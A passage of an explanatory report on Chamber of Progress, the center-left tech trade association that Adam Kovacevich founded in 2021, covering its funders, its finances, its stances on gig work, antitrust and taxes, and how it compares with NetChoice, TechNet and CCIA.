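# Chamber of Progress: its founding in 2021, its center-left position and its turn to AI regulation

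## How Chamber of Progress was founded, by whom and with whose money

Chamber of Progress is a US trade association that represents technology companies in Washington and the state capitals, mainly to Democrats. Adam Kovacevich, a former Democratic press secretary who spent 12 years in Google's policy office, launched it in March 2021 with money from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Uber and nine other companies. The group is based in McLean, Virginia, and calls itself center-left. It is a 501(c)(6), a US tax category for non-profit business leagues, which may lobby and don't have to name their donors publicly. Chamber of Progress publishes the names of its backers, which it calls partner companies, but not how much they pay.

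The group grew out of a change in the Democratic Party. In the Clinton years, the party's centrists courted Silicon Valley. Kovacevich's first job in politics was with one of them. In a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, *Adam Kovacevich on Big Tech Through a Progressive Lens* (2022), he recalled their trips to HP, Cisco and Intel. He said Democrats came to think of tech almost as their own industry, which they never did with energy or healthcare. He said this ended in 2016, when many Democrats went from seeing technology as something that had helped elect Barack Obama to seeing it as something the Russians had used to elect Donald Trump.

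Kovacevich also acknowledged an economic dispute in the same interview, calling the antimonopoly movement's philosophy coherent though he disagreed with it. The movement already had a following among Democrats in September 2017, when a Washington think tank's ouster of a Google critic became a public fight. The Benton Institute's *Breaking from tech giants, Democrats consider becoming an antimonopoly party* summarizes a news report from that month on a young, growing faction that wanted new antimonopoly laws, and on Democrats who believed that closeness to large corporations had cost them the presidency.

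By early 2021, federal and state enforcers were suing Google and Facebook over alleged antitrust violations. MediaPost's *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization* reported that many lawmakers had also proposed repealing or revising Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what users post and for moderating it. According to The Washington Times (2021), Republicans said the platforms censored too much, while liberals called their moderation poor and wanted more government control.

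The large companies had plenty of money to respond with, but allies were harder to find. An analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen, cited by The Washington Times, put their lobbying and campaign contributions for the 2020 election cycle at $124 million. In October 2020 the conservative Heritage Foundation turned down $225,000 from Google and said it would return $150,000 to Facebook. A week before Chamber of Progress appeared, Axios' *Big Tech taps libertarian lifeline in D.C* (2021) described tech companies hiring prominent free-market conservatives to reach the shrinking number of Republicans who still favored leaving the industry alone. But these hires did little to reach Democrats, who now held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

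### Kovacevich's career before 2021

Kovacevich had worked for both Democrats and the tech industry, whose relationship he now wanted to repair. According to the *About Adam* page on his website, his first advocacy campaign was a successful undergraduate effort to bring grapes back to Harvard's dining halls during the United Farm Workers' long boycott. He later became spokesman for Representative Cal Dooley of California, a founder of the New Democrat Coalition, the bloc of moderate House Democrats. MediaPost describes Kovacevich as one of the coalition's founding staff members. He was also a spokesman for Senator Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, both in the Senate and in Lieberman's 2004 presidential campaign, and for Inez Tenenbaum, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina that year. Before joining Google in January 2007, he was communications director of the Information Technology Industry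 Council, a tech trade association.

He was Google's seventh hire in Washington, according to The Washington Times, and rose to lead a 15-person team for US policy strategy and external affairs. The job covered privacy, copyright, taxation and other issues, but a large part of it was antitrust. He led campaigns to win regulators' approval for Google's major acquisitions and managed the company's strategy during the Federal Trade Commission's investigation from 2011 to 2013. The investigation ended largely in Google's favor, as MediaPost noted.

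His website also says that at Google he created new advocacy organizations to promote trust in advertising, "balanced copyright policy", the consumer benefits of disruptive technology, and the use of technology by communities of color. He had therefore tried building industry-backed policy groups before Chamber of Progress, but this time he ran the group himself and many companies paid for it.

He moved from Google to Lime, which rents out electric scooters, as head of government relations for North America and Asia Pacific. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Adam Kovacevich*, credits his team with launching in more than 45 new cities and securing permission for 50,000 more scooters. This lobbying differed from his work at Google because Lime needed a city's consent before it could do business there.

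His political donations mostly matched his work history. LittleSis, a database of ties between business and politics, lists $5,400 from him to Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, and smaller sums to Lieberman, Tenenbaum and Obama. It also lists $6,347 to Google's political action committee and $1,500 to Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican senator from Arkansas.

### Incorporation, launch and first backers

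Chamber of Progress was established some months before its public launch. InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run directory of advocacy groups, dates its establishment to November 2020, citing Virginia's corporation records. In its first tax filing, summarized in ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*, the group reported $150,021 in revenue for 2020 and no spending. A backer had therefore given it money nearly three months before the launch, but the public record does not identify that backer.

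Kovacevich announced the group on Monday, March 29, 2021. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* quoted his description of it as a tech industry coalition "devoted to a progressive society, economy, workforce, and consumer ...". The full mission statement also commits the group to policies for a fairer and more inclusive country "in which all people benefit from technological leaps". Mother Jones' *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan...* noted the following month that the name plays on the US Chamber of Commerce, the traditionally Republican-leaning business federation. The group makes the same comparison in a job notice, Chamber of Progress' *Director, State and Local Government Relations, Northeast Region*, which describes it as an industry group but "not just another business group".

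Axios listed 13 partner companies at the launch:

- Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter;
- Uber, Lime, the car-sharing service Getaround and the self-driving car company Waymo;
- DoorDash, Instacart and the drone-delivery company Wing;
- the property site Zillow and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com.

The Hill's list, as PYMNTS relayed it, differed slightly, with the food-delivery company Grubhub but without Getaround, Wing or Automattic. Both outlets introduced their lists with "include" or "includes", so both may have been incomplete. The 13 names on the Axios list represented 11 separate corporate interests, because Google, Waymo and Wing all belong to Alphabet. Kovacevich's last two employers, Google and Lime, were both funding his new venture. He told Axios that all the partners contributed money but none would sit on the board or vote on policy.

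Kovacevich gave his frankest account of what the companies were paying for in *Adam Kovacevich*, an interview by Frost and Lagana (2022) for the magazine of Brunswick, a communications consultancy. He said public interest groups on the left had once taken money from both companies and foundations. Under pressure to take only foundation money and oppose industry, they had "left a void on the center left", which he meant to fill. He told companies they should be "70% thrilled" to have an effective bulldog and "30% begrudgingly tolerant of the rest".

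He especially wanted companies that were political targets and companies that had trouble getting permission to operate. The launch members included Amazon, Google and Facebook, which were political targets, and scooter, drone and self-driving companies, which needed permits. He had found that companies with neither problem tended to be the ones urging a trade association not to take risks.

Chamber of Progress launched with a campaign on voting rights rather than antitrust or Section 230, and Kovacevich called voting rights the first issue the group was highlighting. In its launch-day release, the group endorsed two federal bills, the For the People Act and the John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act, and opposed more than 250 state proposals that it said would suppress votes (Chamber of Progress, 2021). Kovacevich had already addressed an issue closer to his partners' business in a March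 2 blog post, cited by InfluenceWatch, that celebrated the success of Proposition 22, the California ballot measure that Uber, DoorDash and other gig companies had financed to keep their drivers independent contractors.

### Boards and early staff

Axios named three board members at the launch. Maura Corbett ran the Glen Echo Group, a Washington communications firm she had founded. Julie Samuels was executive director of Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies. Marvin Ammori was chief legal officer of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had been a legal adviser to Google, Apple and Dropbox. Every full tax filing since lists Corbett as secretary and Samuels as treasurer. Ammori isn't listed in any of them, even the one for 2021, so he either served very briefly or was never formally on the board. Randall Rothenberg and Hillary Brill had joined the board by 2022.

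The board appears to play a small role in daily business. Siviq, a site that republishes non-profits' tax filings, lists five voting members for 2022. Corbett, Samuels, Rothenberg and Brill were unpaid, and the group reported that each worked 15 minutes a week. Kovacevich worked full time. Because partner companies also had no votes, he had a great deal of freedom to run the group.

The advisory board was a separate, larger body of volunteers without governing authority. It had 13 members at one point in 2021, among them Corbett, Samuels and Brill. At the launch it included former advisers to Obama and to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, and two sitting Democratic state senators, Jeff Bridges of Colorado and Troy Singleton of New Jersey. Blanca Rubio, a member of the California State Assembly, was also on it in 2021. These legislators had no vote on the group's positions, but their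 seats gave the group, which lobbies state legislatures, a standing connection to sitting members.

Chamber of Progress had five employees by October 2021, but the four besides Kovacevich are hard to identify. Axios, MediaPost and The Washington Times named none of them in their launch coverage. They are also missing from the 2021 tax filing, in which the group had to name only its officers, directors and best-paid staff. In April 2021, Politico published a leaked email in which a Google public affairs employee asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress and mentioned that Google was regularly in touch with the group.

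The filing for 2022 is the first to list staff names and roles. It lists Koustubh Bagchi as vice president for technology policy, Elizabeth Banker as vice president for legal advocacy, Christopher Mackenzie as senior director of communications and Tepring Piquado as senior director of government relations. None of the four is on the list for 2024.

### Growth since 2021

ProPublica's summaries of the filings run to 2024.

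| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.15 million | none | $0.15 million |
| 2021 | $10.6 million | $6.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 2022 | $29.9 million | $24.2 million | $10.3 million |
| 2023 | $8.7 million | $6.5 million | $12.4 million |
| 2024 | $9.7 million | $8.2 million | $14.0 million |

Apart from 2022, the group's income did not trend upward, and it took in slightly less in 2024 than in the first nine months after its public launch. Its savings did grow, and by the end of 2024 they would have covered about 20 months of spending. Nearly all its revenue is reported as "program services", the heading trade associations usually use for members' dues.

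Chamber of Progress quickly spent the money it received in 2022, mostly on public campaigning. That year it paid $10.9 million to Penta Group for public affairs consulting and $6.8 million to Beekeeper Group for communications, advocacy and digital work, according to the filing on Siviq. Those two contractors account for almost three-quarters of the year's spending. It also paid $1.8 million to a strategic communications firm and $666,000 to a pollster, but only $255,000 to outside lobbyists.

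The filing lists most of it under "project expenses", without naming a bill. The timing suggests, but does not confirm, that the money went to antitrust work. Congress was then considering bills against self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over rivals' on its own service, and Kovacevich attacked those bills in both of his interviews from the start of that year. Which partners supplied the extra $20 million or so is not public.

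Spending on salaries grew more steadily, roughly quadrupling from about $650,000 in 2021 to $2.6 million in 2024. Kovacevich's pay rose from $370,000 to $524,000. Eighteen people worked for the group at some point in 2022. Many of the newcomers worked on state politics. Alain Xiong-Calmes, a former aide to Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania, has lobbied for the group in Washington State since 2023, according to the Washington State Public Disclosure Commission's *Chamber of Progress*. By 2024 the group also had a director for the western region.

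Others had experience in the business lobby. Brett Fleming, who handles relations with partner companies, had worked at the US Chamber of Commerce and raised corporate money for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, according to Chamber of Progress' *Brett Fleming*.

Apple, absent at the launch, later joined as a partner, as did Lyft, the ticket marketplace StubHub and the car-sharing company Turo. In early 2022 Kovacevich told Frost and Lagana that the group was starting to "dabble" in cryptocurrency. He divided its work for partners into financial technology, the older internet disputes and what he called civic innovation, meaning deliveries, drones and self-driving cars. According to press reports collected by Currier, a copyright blogger, past or current backers also include the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm a16z and the image generator Midjourney.

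## What "center-left" means, and whether the record fits it

Kovacevich has defined "center-left" mostly by what it excludes. He told MediaPost at the launch that he wanted a debate about what being progressive means, and added, "If you think progressive means reflexively anti-business, we probably won't agree." He told Frost and Lagana that the group was "expressly center left" and spoke for moderate Democrats who have some concerns about tech but aren't ready "to throw the whole industry overboard".

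The label combines progressive goals, such as more equality and wider access to the vote, with a belief that tech companies can help reach them. Many moderate Democrats would agree with both. It is less clear what the group does when a progressive goal would cost a partner company money.

### Kovacevich's argument about Democratic voters

Kovacevich explained why Democrats needed such a group in his two interviews of early 2022. His argument starts from the turn against tech that he dates to 2016. Democratic politicians, he told the Technology Policy Institute, went from almost believing that tech could do no wrong to acting as if it could do no right. He thinks most of their voters never made that turn. He told Frost and Lagana that Democratic voters fall into three types:

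- "Latte liberals" think that new technology preys on people and that big companies dodge taxes. He put them at no more than a third of the Democratic vote, but said they predominate in journalism and political staffing, and that many aides to moderate members are among them.
- "Satisfied urbanites and suburbanites" order through Amazon Prime every few days and rely on Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart. He considered them probably the most important swing part of Biden's vote, but too busy to write letters or turn up at city council meetings.
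- "Dubious dreamers" live in places like Fresno, Stockton, the Bronx and Queens, and are often Black or Hispanic. They would love more tech jobs to come their way, but they are wary of big promises.

All five services in Kovacevich's description of the satisfied voter belong to companies that have funded the group. He hoped to organize the satisfied and the dubious voters as a counterweight to the latte liberals' "cultural power". He also said the group's polling showed that no more than 25% to 30% of Democrats wanted to break up the big companies. He thought the rest wanted to harness the companies' power but were less vocal about it.

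Scott Wallsten, one of the Technology Policy Institute's interviewers, asked why politicians would misread their own voters when they rely so heavily on polls. Kovacevich answered that broad poll questions mislead them. About 70% of people say big tech needs more regulation, but many have second thoughts once they hear about a particular rule. He also said politicians sometimes follow organized interests instead of voters. His example was AB 5, a California law that reclassified many independent contractors as employees. The legislature passed it at the urging of organized labor, and voters then exempted app-based drivers through Proposition 22. He called this a "political market failure".

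The argument is weakest on who has influence in the party. Kovacevich gave no evidence in either interview about the opinions of staff or journalists. Congress also had Democrats who were friendly to tech. He noted himself that Senators Leahy, Coons, Feinstein and Padilla had all questioned the main Senate antitrust bill, and that members of the New Democrat and Blue Dog coalitions had concerns about the House version. The shortage of tech-friendly voices he described was among advocacy groups on the left, which had grown more hostile to industry.

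### What the polls support

Kovacevich's claim about voters is easier to check, although most of the polling comes from groups with a stake in the answer. Fortune (2020) and SurveyMonkey, which had less of a stake, asked 1,276 adults in June 2020 about breaking up big tech firms. Of those adults, 53% wanted no break-ups, while 46% wanted the government to break up at least one company. Facebook was the most common choice, at 27%. The poll covered all adults, so it doesn't refute his figure for Democrats, but it suggests that break-ups had more than fringe support.

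A second poll by the same partners found the lowest opinion of big tech among Republicans, which supports his claim that they are angrier at tech than Democrats are (Fortune, 2021). But the pollsters surveyed people only days after Facebook and Twitter had banned Donald Trump, and even then 44% of Democrats wanted a federal investigation of Facebook.

Chamber of Progress' own polls are less useful than they look. In June 2021 Morning Consult surveyed 1,995 registered voters for the group. According to the group's *Voters Support Tech Regulation But Rank It Low Priority*, 53% supported greater tech regulation and 25% opposed it. After the pollster described the effects of a bill by Representative David Cicilline of Rhode Island, 39% were in support and 45% were opposed. The group presented this as voters changing their minds. As the release describes the questions, though, voters first judged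 regulation in general and then a particular bill. Chamber of Progress opposed that bill and had paid for the poll that described its effects.

The group tried a more balanced format that November, in five polls totaling 3,000 voters in swing states and competitive House districts. Respondents heard cases for and against new competition laws. Chamber of Progress' *What Voters Want* (2022) gives the wording of both. The supporters' case was the general claim that companies harm small businesses and consumers when they favor their own products. The opponents' case was that the laws would "make it impossible for Amazon to offer Prime shipping", stop Google searches from showing Maps results and keep Apple from preloading iMessage on iPhones. Opinion swung 38 points against the laws.

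Those effects were in dispute. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who sponsored the Senate bill, said at a panel discussion, "We're not saying get rid of Google Maps," according to a transcript from her office. Kovacevich replied to a similar denial about Prime in a post, which Chamber of Progress promoted by quoting Politico's summary. Politico wrote that the bill wouldn't explicitly ban Prime, but that the group argued it would undercut important parts of how Amazon offers free two-day shipping. That prediction is arguable, and much weaker than what the group's pollster had told voters.

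Kovacevich had told Frost and Lagana that a company fighting a harmful policy should explain to consumers how the policy would affect the product. The group's polls are good evidence that this works as a campaign message, but a poor guide to what voters would think of the bills after a neutral description. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled voters using its own descriptions in 2022, 59% of Democrats opposed the Senate bill.

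Critics of the industry get the opposite results in much the same way. The Center for American Progress Action Fund and Public Citizen reported that nearly three-quarters of voters wanted stricter regulation and the break-up of tech monopolies. In Tech Oversight Project's *Large Majority of Democrats Nationwide Think Big Corporations Have Too Much Influence* (2024), 77% of Democrats agreed that big tech companies use monopoly power to hurt consumers and destroy small businesses. Only 7% preferred the statement that the companies had built important technologies and shouldn't be penalized for success. Berke, writing for the progressive pollster Data for Progress, reported 70% support for the ACCESS Act, a bill to help users move their data between services. That result hardly contradicts Kovacevich, who has called data portability an interesting idea.

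Polls find that people like tech companies' products but think the companies are too powerful, regardless of who pays for the polling. In TechNet's *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025), 95% of voters found American tech companies' products useful. Kovacevich conceded to Frost and Lagana that 70% to 80% of people say either that tech companies are too powerful or that tech needs more regulation, and he saw no big partisan divide on such questions. A YouGov survey for the Little Tech Association, a new group of smaller companies, found that 71% think the companies are too powerful, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026).

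The group's strongest evidence is that voters care more about other issues. Democrats and independents ranked tech regulation last in all five of its November 2021 polls. After the 2024 election, a Morning Consult poll for the group found that 65% of voters considered high costs the biggest problem in the economy, against 15% for corporate power. But the same poll, published in Chamber of Progress' *New Election Exit Polling* (2024), also found that voters' top three concerns in tech policy were scams, misinformation and consolidation that raises prices. The polls suggest that Democratic politicians have overestimated how much their voters care about the power of tech companies, but they don't show that those voters are content with it.

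Kovacevich's broader lesson from 2024 was that Democrats should "shelve their campaign against companies". Many have not, and some now have a new grievance. In *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), a news column that his office reposted, Rep. Ted Lieu said big American companies would be a top focus for House investigators in 2027 because so many had "bent the knee" to Trump.

### Voting rights, taxes and housing

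The group's first campaign, for voting rights, put it squarely in the Democratic mainstream. No partner company stood to lose, or to gain directly, from the two federal bills it endorsed. Even the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group that attacked Chamber of Progress on its first day, issued a statement on the importance of the For the People Act.

Its support for a higher corporate tax looked more costly. In April 2021 President Biden wanted to raise the rate from 21% to 28% to pay for an infrastructure plan. Fortune (2021) reported that the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, strongly opposed the increase and that the US Chamber of Commerce criticized it. Chamber of Progress broke with both groups and backed it. According to TechSpot's *Tech companies including Amazon, Google, and Uber say they agree*, it called the plan a "deal" that the tech industry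 could support.

Endorsing a higher corporate tax rate was less of a break with the group's funders. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had endorsed a higher rate nine days earlier (Wahba, 2021, *Amazon’s Bezos says he supports a higher corporate tax rate*). Tax researchers told Bloomberg Tax's *HILL TAX BRIEFING* (2021) that companies such as Uber and Google rarely pay anything close to the top rate, and that supporting the increase could give them cover to fight proposals that might hurt more, including a minimum tax. The endorsement also didn't bind any partner. It did not reflect the views of each company that funds the group, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Tech Industry Group Funded by Amazon, Facebook and Google*.

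Later the group started an "Abundance & Affordability Agenda" on the costs of housing, health care, child care and energy, and hired Gary Winslett, a Middlebury College professor, to develop it. Chamber of Progress said the aim was to increase supply and remove barriers to building, and Kovacevich complained that too many Democrats were ignoring the problem. More home building could help Zillow, and more energy would help partners that run data centers, but most of the agenda has little to do with tech. It is also politically useful to the industry because it gives Democrats an explanation of high prices that doesn't involve corporate power.

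### Gig work and the Amazon union vote

The group departs most clearly from the left of the party on labor policy. It opposes reclassifying gig workers as employees, which would entitle them to a minimum wage and overtime but raise costs for Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart. Kovacevich's stated reason is that "most app-based drivers like being their own boss," as he said in Chamber of Progress' *Amicus briefs due in support of California*, a statement against AB 5. The group also supports finding ways to guarantee benefits for all workers without changing their status, according to its *Department of Labor rule endangers gig work*.

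Voters gave this position some support. Proposition 22 passed by 58.4% to 41.6% in heavily Democratic California, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), though after a campaign that the gig companies financed. Chamber of Progress later overstated the result in its release *Voters and workers prefer to let workers choose independent contracting*, which said Californians had voted to annul AB 5, when they had only exempted app-based drivers from it. The release also reported that 60% of battleground-state voters wanted the Biden administration to respect contractors' desire to remain independent. That wording assumes that most contractors want to remain independent, which is one of the main points in dispute.

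The group's economic case comes from a study by Robert Shapiro and Luke Stuttgen, two former White House economists. They estimated that a national reclassification rule would cover 4.4 million people and cost 3.4 million of them income. Chamber of Progress' *New Study Finds Millions Could Lose Work if U.S. Reclassifies Contractors* (2022) breaks down the losses:

- 1.52 million people whose disability, illness or family duties rule out a traditional job;
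- 1.14 million who would lose freelance work that they do on top of a regular job;
- 769,000 who could take a regular job but wouldn't find one.

More than three-quarters of the total thus depends on employee status ruling out part-time or flexible work. US law allows employees to work part-time and choose their shifts if the employer agrees, so the estimate is largely a prediction about what companies would offer.

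The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, said in its *Letter to Congress on Labor Protections for App-Based Workers* that 72% of app-based workers work full time and that companies deprive them of basic protections by "unilaterally calling them" contractors. In Shapiro and Stuttgen's breakdown, which covers contractors of every kind, only about a third of the people a rule would reclassify are full-time contractors. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap helps explain why each side thinks it speaks for the workers.

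Chamber of Progress's response to the Amazon union vote is harder to reconcile with the label. In April 2021, workers at the company's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted 1,798 to 738 against joining a union. Chamber of Progress called the result a "progressive story", according to Vice's *World’s Most Powerful Tech Companies Celebrate Bessemer Union Loss*. Kovacevich argued that low wages are the main reason workers unionize, so the vote was a "pretty powerful signal" that these workers felt they earned fair pay. He acknowledged that unions can help where employers treat workers unfairly.

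The vote was weak evidence that workers were satisfied with their wages, because Amazon had held compulsory anti-union meetings and urged employees to vote at a mailbox installed on its site. That November a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board threw out the result, largely because of the mailbox, and ordered a new election. Amazon was the only Chamber of Progress partner with a direct stake in the vote. A center-left group could reasonably have stayed out, or accepted the workers' choice without celebrating it.

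### The antitrust bills

The Cicilline and Klobuchar bills would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products. A companion bill by Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington would have forced the companies to sell some businesses. The bills targeted Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. All but Microsoft were Chamber of Progress partners then or later.

Kovacevich opposed a self-preferencing ban mainly because he thought it would make products less convenient, and he compared it to selling cars without windshield wipers or a radio. He also objected to rules written for five companies. If Amazon shouldn't see the sales data of sellers it competes with, he told the Technology Policy Institute, then neither should Costco. He acknowledged that the other side is concerned less about consumers than about suppliers such as Yelp and Spotify that depend on a rival's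 platform. He offered as a model a narrow federal rule, applied to every airline, on how long passengers can be kept waiting on the tarmac.

Another of his objections had more to do with progressive politics. Klobuchar's bill would have banned discrimination against "similarly situated" apps and services. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, read this as a way to stop platforms from removing conservative speech and apps, and Kovacevich thought that reading was right. Regardless of their views on Amazon, Democrats who wanted platforms to remove hate speech had reason to worry about this.

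The group's allies on this issue came mostly from the right and from business. In June 2021 it signed a letter against the House bills, which appears in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Joins HJC Letter Opposing Cicilline Jayapal Bills*. The other signers included Americans for Prosperity, the conservative group founded by the Koch brothers, and other free-market and industry groups. Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, reintroduced the Senate bill in 2026, and Chamber of Progress signed another letter, ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026). Its co-signers included the US Chamber of Commerce and ALEC Action, a conservative group, but also Third Way, a center-left think tank.

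Those alliances don't make the position right-wing, because the bill had Republican sponsors and moderate Democrats had been uneasy about it for years. The New Democrat Coalition (2021) wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi about the House package within a week of the bills' introduction. But opposing the bills didn't require a commitment to progressive goals, since Chamber of Progress's conservative co-signers also opposed them.

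### The front-group charge

Critics accused Chamber of Progress of being a front group on the day it launched. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Latest Big Tech Front Group Admits Plans To Trick Lawmakers* (2021) compared the group's methods to those of the tobacco and oil industries. Sarah Miller, the project's director, said tech companies had "long co-opted social justice language to camouflage their intentions". Jane Chung of Public Citizen called the group a "sleight of hand" that used progressive slogans to advance corporate interests. Klobuchar called it the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce and said the actual Chamber of Commerce at least "has a real name".

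Chamber of Progress names its partners and calls itself a tech industry coalition, so it isn't a front group if that means a group that hides its backers. The more serious charge is that it supports progressive causes to get Democrats to listen, then uses that access to protect its funders. Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, went further in *Silicon Valley’s Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), saying the group's goal was "turning Silicon Valley's policy preferences into the Democratic platform". It accused Kovacevich of using Kamala Harris's defeat to blame the party's left, which had obstructed the group's lobbying.

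Some of the evidence supports the critics. Kovacevich told Mother Jones that the group would pursue its goals on taxes, climate and voting through steps like hosting events and publishing op-eds. That is modest compared with the group's heavy campaign spending the following year, although the public record doesn't show which issues that money went to.

Kovacevich replies that his critics define progressivism too narrowly. He told the Technology Policy Institute that someone can be "a proud progressive Democrat" and still see technology as a tool for equality and opportunity. Some elected Democrats agreed, including Representative Ami Bera of California, a New Democrat, who said in the group's first press release that the coalition's members "support innovation and common-sense regulation".

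Kovacevich's views are probably sincere. The Revolving Door Project points to his donation to Jim Jordan, a hard-line Republican congressman, as a sign that they aren't. But Google lobbyists commonly gave to both parties, and his politics closely resemble those of Cal Dooley, the New Democrat he worked for before any tech company employed him. His sincerity doesn't answer the critics, though, because companies that want a friendly Democratic voice can fund someone who already agrees with them.

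It matters more whether the group has ever taken positions against its funders' interests. The best example is from February 2022, when its founder, Kovacevich, endorsed a House bill to raise merger fees and give the antitrust agencies more money, while the Federal Trade Commission was suing Facebook. Tom Lenard, another of the interviewers, asked why he would fund an agency that he expected to bring misguided cases. Kovacevich stood by the idea, saying that losing such cases might force the agencies to change strategy. The fees would have been trivial for companies of Facebook's size, but the money would have helped pay for lawsuits against them.

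## How it differs from NetChoice, TechNet and CCIA

Chamber of Progress gives the companies that fund it no vote on its positions, so Kovacevich could endorse more money for the antitrust agencies without asking Facebook. He presents this rule as an improvement on how older tech associations work. Fortune's *Disrupters storm D.C. sorta* (2014) described an "alphabet soup" of groups representing the industry in Washington, seven years before Chamber of Progress joined them. Three of the best known, NetChoice, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), share funders with Chamber of Progress.

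### The three older groups

NetChoice dates from 2001 and, according to its *About Us*, began as a coalition of online businesses facing barriers to e-commerce and works to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". It is well to the right of Chamber of Progress. Limited government is one of its stated principles, and its board includes Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230. It also has close ties to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and conservative state legislators together to write model bills. ALEC once named NetChoice its private sector member of the year, and a biography of NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, in ICANN's *About me* lists him as a member of an ALEC board.

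NetChoice relies mainly on lawsuits. It won an injunction against a Maine law on how minors could use online services, and the state repealed the law in 2010. It later sued six states over internet sales taxes, and now runs a litigation center with two directors. It has sued Republican states such as Texas and Florida and Democratic ones such as California and Maryland.

TechNet mostly lobbies, though it has joined NetChoice in a suit against the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The venture capitalist John Doerr and John Chambers of Cisco co-founded it in 1997. TechNet's *Our Story* describes it as a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives". It has nearly 100 member companies, according to TechNet's *Linda Moore*.

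TechNet has a very large state operation. Its *Benefits of Membership* reports that the group worked on 775 bills in 45 states in 2024, with eight regional directors, and that its position prevailed 87% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, since most state bills die whether or not anyone lobbies against them. TechNet also sells access. Executives come to Washington each spring to meet members of Congress, and the group's political action committees raise money for candidates.

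CCIA is the oldest of the four groups. CCIA says seven tech company chief executives started it in 1972, and it campaigns for "open markets, open systems, and open networks". It has a wider reach than the others, with operations in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It doesn't present itself as an ally of either party. In the US it has repeatedly gone to court alongside NetChoice.

| | Who funds it | Who decides | Party it courts | Main tools | Large funders shared with another of the four |
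|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Partner companies | Kovacevich and a board without partner companies | Democrats | Lobbying, polls, public campaigns, supporting briefs | Google, Amazon, Apple; Meta until 2024 |
| NetChoice | Member companies | Its president, working with members | Mostly Republicans, judging by its principles and ALEC ties | Lawsuits, testimony | Meta, among others |
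| TechNet | Member companies | Staff, on positions that members endorse | Both | State and federal lobbying, meetings, campaign money | Google, Amazon, among others |
| CCIA | Member companies | A board that includes member companies | Neither in particular | Lawsuits, lobbying in the US and abroad | Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta |

The overlap extends to the groups' leadership. Kent Walker of Google and David Zapolsky of Amazon, who run their companies' global affairs, sit on TechNet's executive council. Google, Amazon and Apple also have seats on CCIA's board, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*. Tech Oversight Project's *Amazons DC Influence Operation* (2023), a report critical of the company, counted nearly 600 groups that Amazon supported financially in 2022, including TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

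It also has a reason to pay for a group that specializes in Democrats. In September 2025, with Republicans in control of Washington, Chamber of Progress started an initiative to repair Democrats' relationship with Silicon Valley before the 2026 midterms. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) reported that Dave Vorland, whom the group hired to lead the initiative, said Democrats could benefit from the industry's ample money. Such a project would be awkward for TechNet, because its members pay it to be on good terms with both parties.

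### No vote and no veto

Kovacevich had experience with the older model. His website says he served on the boards of the Information Technology Industry Council and the Internet Association, then the leading lobby for internet companies. He told Frost and Lagana that company representatives were basically running several of the associations he belonged to, and that these had "devolved into companies vetoing each other back and forth". When members can veto each other, an association can act only on issues where they agree, and they often disagree on the most important ones.

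Under his alternative, partners pay but have no board seat, vote or veto. According to its profile in The National Law Review, the group doesn't speak for individual partners and keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree". The other three give companies a more formal role in governance.

The rule meant that partners couldn't stop the group from fighting leading Democrats over bills that didn't affect them. Kovacevich said some of the smaller partners "don't care about the anti-trust issues at all", and they might well have objected to the fight if they had sat on a board of member companies.

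He therefore told companies that they should be 70% thrilled and put up with the rest. He said the alternative was to be "20% ho-hum happy" with a "bland, neutral association", though he admitted that some companies prefer that.

Kovacevich compared his group's setup to that of the US Chamber of Commerce. The comparison is loose, because business executives fill most of the US Chamber's board, while Chamber of Progress keeps its funders further from formal decisions.

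### The end of the Internet Association

Nine months after Chamber of Progress launched, the Internet Association closed when its board voted to dissolve it in December 2021. The association had called itself the "unified voice of the internet economy", and its members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

Much of what went wrong at the Internet Association fits Kovacevich's diagnosis. The group had long defended Section 230, but its members increasingly disagreed about the law, according to Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold at end of year* (2021). A source told Axios that paralysis on big policy issues had slowed it down. It also stayed out of antitrust, the issue that most threatened its largest members. BloombergQuint's *Tech Loses Once Powerful Lobbying Group Amid Industry Divisions* noted how hard it was to balance the interests of Amazon and Google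 with those of niche companies such as Ancestry.com and Handy, a home-cleaning service.

But the association closed when it did because of money. Microsoft and Uber had left the month before, and Axios' source said Microsoft's exit had put it in a financial crisis. Taking away companies' votes would not have prevented that. The history of other tech lobbying groups is also evidence against a general rule that member-run associations stall. CCIA has lasted for more than 50 years and TechNet for almost 30, both with companies closely involved in their decisions.

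### Tests of its independence

Under the no-vote rule, a company has no veto, but it can still have influence. It can talk to the staff, suggest people to hire, offer extra money for a campaign it likes, or leave.

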